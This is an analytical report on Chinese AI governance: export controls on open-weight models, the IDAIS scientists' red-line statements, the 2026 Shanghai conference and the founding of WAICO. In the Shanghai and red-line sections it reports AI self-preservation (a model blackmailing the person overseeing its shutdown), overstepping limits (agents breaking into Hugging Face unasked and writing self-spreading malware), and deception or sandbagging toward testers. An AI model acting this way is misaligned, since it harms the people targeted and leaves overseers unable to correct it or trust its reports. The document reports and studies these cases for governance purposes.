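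At about the same time, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin offers three possible reasons: the companies didn't yet know about the plan, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than a general retreat from open weights.

The last of these looks right so far. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of export controls with 40 new entries, 23 of them on AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. EconoTimes reported that it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict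 exports of technology for discovering software flaws.

The draft covers models with restricted technology that a company deploys abroad, but not online access to a model in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

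Six days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for years, so the announcement mattered mainly because it showed that a registration existed and that open-weight companies could complete it. Wagner and Lindblad concluded at the end of October that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

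The draft seems to be mostly about rivalry. It is meant to keep sensitive data and core technology in China, and Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times explained it in those terms. A safety rule would guard against misuse by criminals in China as well as abroad, whereas an export rule restricts only foreign access. But a company that posts weights online can't easily keep foreigners from downloading them, so in practice an export rule also restricts publication. The registration could therefore become China's first official checkpoint for open-weight models before release. It isn't publicly known whether officials examine a model's dangerous abilities at that point or only look for state secrets and valuable technology.

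Lawfare's contributors doubt that the Chinese government will long tolerate the public release of powerful models whose safeguards anybody can remove. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* expects that officials may sort open models into tiers and control the riskier ones more closely. Somebody would then have to test each model and assign it to a tier before the company published its weights. Chinese institutes have much of the expertise for this, but at present they would need the developer's permission to do it.

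## Scientists' dialogues on extreme risk

Since 2023, some of the scientists behind China's testing institutes have joined foreign colleagues in asking governments to take much stronger powers over AI developers. They meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Andrew Yao started with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Each meeting lasts a few days and ends with a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements.

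| Meeting | Hosts or partners | Some Chinese signatories | Some foreign signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Bengio, Russell |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng of Zhipu | Bengio, Hinton, Russell |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Tang Jie of Zhipu | Bengio, Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson |
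| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Wei Kai of CAICT | Bengio, Hinton, Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Bengio, Russell |

### Ditchley Park

More than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute. Some of them signed a statement released on 31 October, just before the first AI safety summit. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

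The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require outside audits of leading developers. They said operators should immediately shut down any AI system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. That would be nearly impossible for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

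The Chinese version is stronger than the English in two places. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in Chinese they believe that it will. In English, developers of the most advanced models should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross the red lines. The Chinese adds that this is to get the regulators' approval, which is close to a licence. Both differences may be translation accidents, but Chinese readers saw the stronger version above Yao's name.

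### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the meeting's main organiser, the Safe AI Forum, as a project of the research group FAR.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories. Thirteen came from Chinese institutions and companies, among them ByteDance's head of research.

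They agreed on five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out in a sentence or two each. The signatories left the exact tests for later. One plausible set would be:

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Evidence of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create an equally able system, without explicit human approval and help | It starts a working copy on another machine, or trains a better successor, when nobody has approved this |
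| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Logs show it collecting money, accounts or access that its task didn't require |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | In a supervised trial, people with the model do far better at key design steps than similar people with only the internet |
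| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | It breaks into a realistic copy of a well-defended network from start to finish without help |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | Testers repeatedly judge it safe when other evidence proves that it isn't |

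Replication is the easiest of these to test, because a copy either runs or doesn't. Self-improvement is harder to judge. A company that lets AI agents design most of its next model has approved the work, but at some point its staff contribute too little to count as helping, and the signatories didn't say where that point is.

The power-seeking line depends on the word "unduly". An agent that maintains a company's servers may have good reason to ask for an administrator's password. If it keeps the password after the job and creates a second account for itself, it has much more clearly crossed the line. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the task required as well as what the agent did.

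A model's help with weapons must be compared with what people can find on the internet, since a model that repeats what anyone can look up adds little. The scientists who met in London in 2026 cited controlled studies in which AI gave people substantial help in writing virology procedures, compared with internet access alone. Writing a procedure is only one part of making a weapon, so these studies don't prove that a model has crossed the line, but they suggest that models are close to it.

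The cyberattack line covers what a model is able to do, so testers could find that a model had crossed it before the model attacked anyone. In the nearest real case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to. Whether that counts as crossing the line depends on how much harm the break-in did.

Deception is the hardest of the five red lines to detect, because a model that deceives its testers every time leaves them nothing to find. Failed attempts show that a model tries to deceive, but the red line is about consistent success. Testers could instead build a model with a known hidden flaw and see whether a separate team, not told about the flaw, can find it. If good teams keep missing it, the tests for the other four red lines don't deserve much trust either.

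To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted countries to register models and training runs above thresholds of computing power or capability. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe. Companies' own safety policies use similar capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, none of them Chinese.

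On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS, which had an interest in reporting a positive reception. A Financial Times report, reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, interpreted the officials' presence as tacit endorsement.

### Venice

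IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which scientists drew up in Venice, proposes early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A model under these thresholds would need only limited testing. Above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that the system's design is safe. Governments could also require approval from independent experts before any further training or release.

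Engineers in other dangerous industries routinely write safety cases, but the signatories admit in the same statement that nobody has yet developed the science needed to control very advanced AI. A government that applied the rule strictly would in effect ban the most advanced models until that science existed. Some signatories would welcome that, but it is a much bigger request than the word "framework" suggests.

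They also called for safety authorities in different countries to agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies, and for researchers to find ways for one country to check another's claims without seeing its secrets, for instance through audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting, compares the dialogues with scientists' meetings during the Cold War. Those scientists kept talking when their governments hardly did, which is an encouraging precedent. The comparison is less encouraging about verification, because an inspector can count missiles, while a model is a file that someone can copy in secret.

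### Shanghai

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the two Chinese hosts. Fifteen of the 32 signatories came from Chinese organisations. This seems to have been Hinton's first visit to China, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, so he presumably signed the Beijing statement from abroad.

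In the earlier statements, the signatories had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. In Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Developers had published evidence of this in the months before. CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* describes a safety test in which an Anthropic model learned that it would be shut down and tried to blackmail the person responsible over an extramarital affair. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the model trying to write self-spreading malware and leaving hidden notes for future versions of itself.

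The word "propensity" is open to fair criticism, because researchers design such tests to tempt the model and the results may show little about how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face a year later makes this criticism less convincing, since the agents left their test environment and did damage that nobody had planned.

Deception also makes other safety tests less reliable, because a model that deliberately gives poor answers in a test on pathogens will look safe to its developer and the regulator.

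The signatories made three requests:

- Governments should require developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them rigorously, have experts attack their safeguards, and monitor them both before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Governments and companies should invest in "safe-by-design" research, which aims to build safety into a system from the beginning instead of adding it afterwards.

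The second request differs slightly from the Beijing red lines, three of which concern what a system is able to do. The Shanghai version covers actions that AI must never take. Countries may find a ban on actions easier to agree on, because a company can keep a powerful model as long as it doesn't take those actions. The disadvantage is that there may be no proof of a violation until it has caused harm.

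The scientists presented the statement to senior officials and company executives, whom IDAIS doesn't name. During the meeting, Hinton, Yao and two American technology executives also saw Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and the foreign guests said progress must be balanced with safety, according to Concordia AI. According to the Shanghai government's English summary, the guests praised the city's industry and governance. A few days later, Hinton told Long Teng, a vice minister of science, that AI must remain under human control. Long replied that China attached great importance to both development and safety.

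Hinton came away from his trip to China impressed by a Politburo member's grasp of the danger, but the published accounts are much blander. None mentions deception or reports that an official accepted any of the three requests. Chinese officials rarely depart from approved wording in public, so their silence doesn't prove that they disagreed.

Chinese business media covered the subject openly. TMTPost reported that Hinton had signed the "Shanghai Consensus" with more than 20 other experts, and presented this as part of a commitment to global governance. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), Yao told the news outlet Yicai that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, came without theoretical guarantees. Editors evidently didn't consider the topic too sensitive to print,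 though they could tie it to a famous visitor and a conference the government wanted to promote.

### London

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about AI-driven attacks by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text, in which the signatories predict that people with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They expect biological misuse to follow and mention loss of control only as a later risk.

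The signatories want governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber abilities that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release, under a legal agreement instead of voluntary promises. They want trusted defenders to get each model early so they can fix their systems. For open-weight models, they want developers to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they admit this will only slow the spread of that knowledge. They also call for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

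Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the statement in English. The new subject was probably a good political choice, because Beijing and Washington both fear hackers who work for no government and can discuss them without admitting that their own companies might lose control of a model. The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

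Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, which was similar to what the scientists had asked for. Its founder had signed the Beijing statement, and its chief scientist had signed the Venice one. Z.ai could have had the idea independently, but its leaders had been discussing the problem for two years.

The signatories' request for money has weakened over time. At Ditchley Park and again in Beijing, they asked for a third of AI research budgets. In Venice they asked for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending, and in London they gave no figure. A speaker at a forum in Shanghai in July 2024 suggested 10%, according to Concordia AI.

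### Papers and other dialogues

Some of the same people also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Yao was the third lead author, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan were among the other co-authors. Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation. Co-authors have to accept an argument as well as its conclusion, so the article is somewhat better evidence of shared views than a signature at the end of a three-day meeting.

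Singapore runs a similar exchange with government backing. The head of its AI safety institute, Kwok-Yan Lam, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to the institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which updates a 2025 list of research problems to cover more capable agents and growing misuse. Governments can easily support such a list because it sets priorities for research and doesn't require any company to stop its work.

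Track 2 talks, between scholars or former officials without government authority, are usually more private. In *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), R. David Edelman looks back on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS), argues in an essay published by the centre that such talks don't make headlines but reduce misjudgement. This claim is plausible but nearly impossible to measure, because no one can count the misunderstandings that were avoided.

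These talks could also produce more technical results. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan suggested that experts from both countries compare how they test models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, the problem from Shanghai. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that the Chinese side needs a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

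### Tracing an idea into official texts

The best candidate for influence on a Chinese official document is the idea of registering models according to how powerful they are.

| Date | Document | What to register |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | Ditchley Park statement | Models above a certain capability threshold |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | Models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability |
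| 9 September 2024 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold |

The Beijing proposal may have influenced TC260's framework, since officials heard it six months before TC260 published the framework and the wording is close. The scientists repeated the request in Venice only a day before publication, which was too late to affect the framework.

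This shows only that TC260's drafters could have taken the idea from the scientists. They may also have borrowed it from the American government, which had ordered developers to report very large training runs. That order came out the day before the Ditchley statement. Another possible source is Zhang Linghan's draft law of March 2024, which also singled out models by computing power. The idea then went no further, since the CAC's filing system still has no such threshold.

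The scientists and the Chinese government have also used similar words to mean different things. At Ditchley Park and in Venice, the scientists called AI *safety* a global public good, by which they meant that countries should pay for safety research and share it. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI itself "an international public good". That is an argument for spreading the technology, and a government could accept it without restricting any models.

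China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Foreign Ministry published in October 2023 before the scientists released their first statement, already called for AI to be safer, more reliable and more controllable. Some ideas in the scientists' statements may have come from Chinese institutes. According to Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow warning lines below the red lines in July 2024. Two months later, two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement, which included early-warning thresholds.

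In July 2026, three months after the London meeting, the chair's statement of the World AI Conference urged countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, as MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports. The London signatories had asked for the same thing in more detail, but by July concern about AI-enabled hacking was so widespread that the request could have had many other sources.

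### Whom the scientists speak for

A common objection is that the signatories represent few people in China, and the group is certainly small. Yao has signed all five statements, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed three of the first four. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of the country's technical papers on frontier safety, which were appearing at nearly 15 a month. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four statements. Foreigners who meet the same dozen people at every conference could easily overestimate how worried the rest of the country is.

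Even within this circle, agreement may be limited. Zeng, Guan and colleagues want red lines to bind the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems, which would put more pressure on governments. Dong Ting of Tsinghua points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that verification can't remove the politics, because somebody still has to decide where to draw the red lines.

The usual reply is that a few people can matter greatly in a system where a few leaders decide. Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, Fu is a former vice foreign minister, and Yao has received a personal letter from Xi. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council, where, according to MIRI, he warned that AI could cause human extinction. None of them needs to persuade the public or most AI researchers to get a recommendation to a minister.

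This reply shows that participants in the dialogues have access to China's leaders, but not that they influence them. The leaders also hear from economists, generals and company founders, most of whom want faster development. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to technological progress and rivalry with other countries. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that the government backs CnAISDA, which has several of the same members, mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. The government may tolerate the dialogues for the same reason. A former diplomat like Fu can explain China's position to foreigners as well as report their concerns back in China.

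The two signatories from CAICT may be more useful evidence than the famous names. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work for the industry ministry's think tank and hold posts in the alliance that drew up Chinese companies' safety commitments. Seven months after they signed in Shanghai, CAICT released a version of its safety benchmark with much more emphasis on frontier risks. They may well have signed because CAICT was already giving those risks more attention, but in either case, people with influence over how China tests its models signed the warning about deception.

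## The Shanghai conference and the new world AI organisation

The World AI Conference (WAIC) has met in Shanghai every year since 2018. Robots and start-ups still fill most of the floor space, but in 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its title. The government now uses the opening day to explain what it wants from other countries. Above all, it wants developing countries to have more access to AI and more say over the rules. Safety has been a smaller theme, but Xi Jinping addressed it in person in July 2026.

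### The 2023 Initiative and Bletchley

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, opens by describing AI's great opportunities and hard-to-foresee risks, and gives development and security equal weight. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and always keep AI under human control.

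Much of the rest of the Initiative is about power between countries. It states that every country should have an equal right to develop AI, and that none should form exclusive groups or exploit a technological monopoly to hold others back. It also supports talks, within the UN framework, on an international institution to govern AI.

Two weeks later, China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, intentionally or not, and listed control among the unsolved problems. China's Initiative has no comparable warning. The declaration created no obligations, and China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed the next day to work with leading companies on testing models. Wu Zhaohui, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit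 that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI.

### Li Qiang's two conferences

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference, which issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The declaration has sections on development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. Most of its safety proposals, such as testing systems according to their level of risk, were already in the 2023 Initiative. China had a bigger diplomatic success that week in New York, where the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and equipment to use a technology.

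Li returned to the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, perhaps with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). The conference released a global action plan the same day. The English version, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI first as a driving force of a new industrial revolution and includes safety as one of its thirteen points.

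The plan also supports a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN dialogue among governments, both of which diplomats were still negotiating. The General Assembly settled their terms a month later in resolution 79/325 (2025). China was also proposing an organisation of its own. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders on 1 November 2025, and by June 2026 officials were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

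### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The 2026 conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, along with 432 foreign speakers, according to *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026). Xi attended in person for the first time. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) presents his visit as part of an effort to challenge American dominance.

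Xi built the keynote, published in English as *Full text* (2026), around four questions: how to get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how to handle the ethical problems of new technology, and how to bring AI to everyone while the gap between countries widens. In the four "observations" that followed, he said governments should encourage open source and innovation, take the risks seriously, protect the diversity of cultures, and agree on global rules in which the UN has an important role.

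Xi's observation on risk takes up about a hundred words of a speech well over ten times as long. He calls for AI to be a trusted tool and for governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He says they should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He mentions loss of control once, near the end, when he calls on governments to keep refining their measures against it.

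Most of this was already official language.

| Point in the speech | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| AI always under human control | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi at the Politburo's study session on AI, April 2025 |
| Inherent and secondary risks | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2025 |
| Loss of control | Xi on future technologies in general, January 2026; no known earlier use by Xi about AI in particular |

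In the third row, "secondary" translates the same Chinese word, *yansheng* (衍生), that TC260 uses for its "derivative" risks, which include AI escaping from human control. TC260's inherent risks include models that deceive their testers. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, takes the distinction between the two kinds of risk as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. It is better evidence that the technical committee's vocabulary had reached Xi's speechwriters. The speech also influenced TC260, which in September put Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response into version 3.0 of its framework.

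"Loss of control" is more specific than "controllable", a word Chinese officials have used for years. Arcesati notes that a "controllable" technology may be one that the Party controls, one that hackers can't get into, or simply one made in China. "Loss of control" probably refers to AI systems going wrong. But Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share foreign researchers' concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people intend. An essay published in the Party's theory journal a day before the speech seemed to treat human control as the preservation of human judgement and power. By that definition, staff who approve whatever an obedient AI suggests have already lost some control. The journal's later article on an "intelligence explosion" is much closer to the foreign researchers' concern, so there is less reason for Arcesati's doubt now than there was in July.

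Xi's place on the programme also affected how people received his remarks. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list, according to Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, but Xi made it the second of his four points. He had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo at the conference that the remarks could have been the researcher's own.

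Lu attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most powerful systems as a distant problem for other countries. Now that the models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to address foreigners' fears. Lu doesn't claim to know whether the change is sincere, but the explanation fits either way, because a country with better models has both more to fear from them and more to sell.

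### The objection to "overstretching" security

Xi ended his observation on risk by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American export controls on chips. TC260 likewise counts losing access to foreign chips and software as an AI risk. China therefore sees being cut off from technology as a security problem, so Xi could discuss it alongside human control as part of the same topic.

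A safety measure can also be a trade restriction. Suppose several governments agreed to sell the most powerful chips only to companies that let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities. Supporters would call this a safety rule, but China could cite Xi's sentence to reject it as overstretching. China's own practice has also become harder to reconcile with that sentence. Three months after the speech, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and a foreign customer could make the same complaint about those.

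Xi was much more definite about help for developing countries. Over five years, China will offer them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. The training is modest, since if 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each could send about eight people a year. But observers can check in 2031 whether China has kept these promises. Xi made no similarly checkable promise on safety, such as a number of joint tests or a date for a common standard.

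### The chair's statement

As chair, China issued the conference's fullest text on frontier AI risk, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026). Four of its fifteen points deal mainly with safety. One repeats Xi's language on human control. In the next, China warns that the newest models could threaten finance, power, telecommunications and transport, and asks the world's leading AI companies to develop AI prudently and fit their models with the necessary guardrails. The other two cover AI agents and misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. China says that agents should have defined powers and leave traceable records, and that countries should set up crisis-management and emergency-response arrangements for such misuse.

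The request to leading companies goes further than anything in Xi's speech, because it concerns how developers build and release models, not only how governments respond. It would apply first to American companies, whose models Chinese security officials fear. But Moonshot had released Kimi K3 just before the conference, so at least one Chinese developer arguably belonged in the same group. A chair's statement is the weakest kind of diplomatic document, because the host issues it on its own authority and the other delegations don't have to accept any of it.

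Around the time of the conference, the CAC published an initiative on the global governance of agents, and the NDRC published a plan for cooperation on AI development. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that the CAC's initiative has a section on respecting "diverse governance models", while the NDRC's plan promises public scientific goods for the Global South. She thinks both were written for the nearly all governments that have no leading AI company of their own.

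### What WAICO is

Li's proposal became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke. The agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

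Besides China, the first countries to sign were 12 Asian and 10 African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the Asian members. No major Western democracy signed. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members.

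The agreement also sets out WAICO's functions, organs, decision-making procedures and membership rules, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Official summaries do not specify which organs it will have, who will fund it, how members will vote, or how many of them must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Funding and voting rules will largely determine how independent WAICO is of its host. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, for example, China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need a three-quarters majority.

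Xi told the conference that WAICO had "come into being", but no member had yet ratified the agreement to create it. Signing a treaty of this kind normally expresses an intention to join, and a country binds itself when it ratifies. China was the first member to ratify. The NPC Standing Committee approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the Foreign Ministry was still describing WAICO as in preparation, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), so it was almost certainly not yet in operation.

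### Is safety part of its job?

On paper, WAICO's remit includes safety. The agreement commits it to steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives, but the main functions it names are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. The RCC is a communications body of post-Soviet states, six of which signed the agreement.

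The work programme looks different. Xinhua reported three priorities in July:

- capacity-building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and spreading China's "AI Plus" approach of using AI across the economy
- support for the UN, its development goals and its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation

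None of these is about dangerous models. The same report reassures governments that membership won't put "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, argues that the organisation is needed because global governance is slow and fragmented and developing countries are poorly represented. In November the Foreign Ministry again described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

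Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants to use a Chinese open-weight model to advise nurses in rural clinics. WAICO could train the engineers, find a supplier and agree on a standard for exchanging patient records. It might also help the ministry check how often the model gives harmful medical advice, which would contribute to safety in a country without a testing institute. But nothing in the three priorities would lead the developer to check, before releasing the weights, whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen.

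Technical standards are the most plausible way for WAICO to extend its present programme to frontier AI risk. Several people Graylin met at the conference told him, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. At a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, speakers proposed that countries keep their own laws but share a vocabulary for AI incidents, a format for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. WAICO's members could adopt such a scheme without restricting anyone's AI development, but it would be of limited use unless the countries where most of the leading AI companies are based also took part.

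### A rival to the United Nations or a supplement

The UN held its first meeting of all members devoted to AI governance, the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, ten days before the signing. The two programmes overlap a great deal.

| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all 193 UN members | 38 founding members by November 2026 |
| Basis | General Assembly resolution | Treaty that each member must ratify |
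| Help for poorer countries | Proposed Global Fund for AI, to cover skills, data and affordable computing power; a network of training centres | Training, technical cooperation, joint research, matching of suppliers and users |
| Scientific advice | Separate independent panel | None announced |
| Safety | First choice of most non-government groups that sent in views; governments put capacity-building first | Among the purposes, but not among the three priorities |

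On what Graylin calls the competitive reading, China wants WAICO to set standards and make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of moving the Global South onto Chinese AI. She thinks Xi is betting that countries that can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere will find a Shanghai alternative attractive.

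The idea's history supports this reading. In 2023 China wanted countries to discuss creating an institution within the UN framework. In 2026 it helped found one outside the UN, with headquarters in China and a fifth of the UN's members.

On the other reading, WAICO could complement the UN's work. Its planned activities closely match those of the proposed Global Fund, so the two could share the work, and training a Laotian engineer in Shanghai doesn't stop the UN from running a course in Geneva. The chair's statement supports both the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That was a polite remark about WAICO's origins, not an endorsement. Guterres also said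 that a handful of countries can't govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table.

Graylin concludes that the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary reading is right about the substance, and he recommends that Western governments seek observer status instead of staying away. This is sensible for training, where two programmes are better than one, but less clearly so for standards, because a hospital system built to one set may not work with equipment built to another. If WAICO's members mostly adopt the standards of existing international bodies, the organisation will supplement those bodies. China has some reason to allow this, since it has already led the work on dozens of international AI standards. If WAICO writes its own standards, the competitive reading will be much more plausible.

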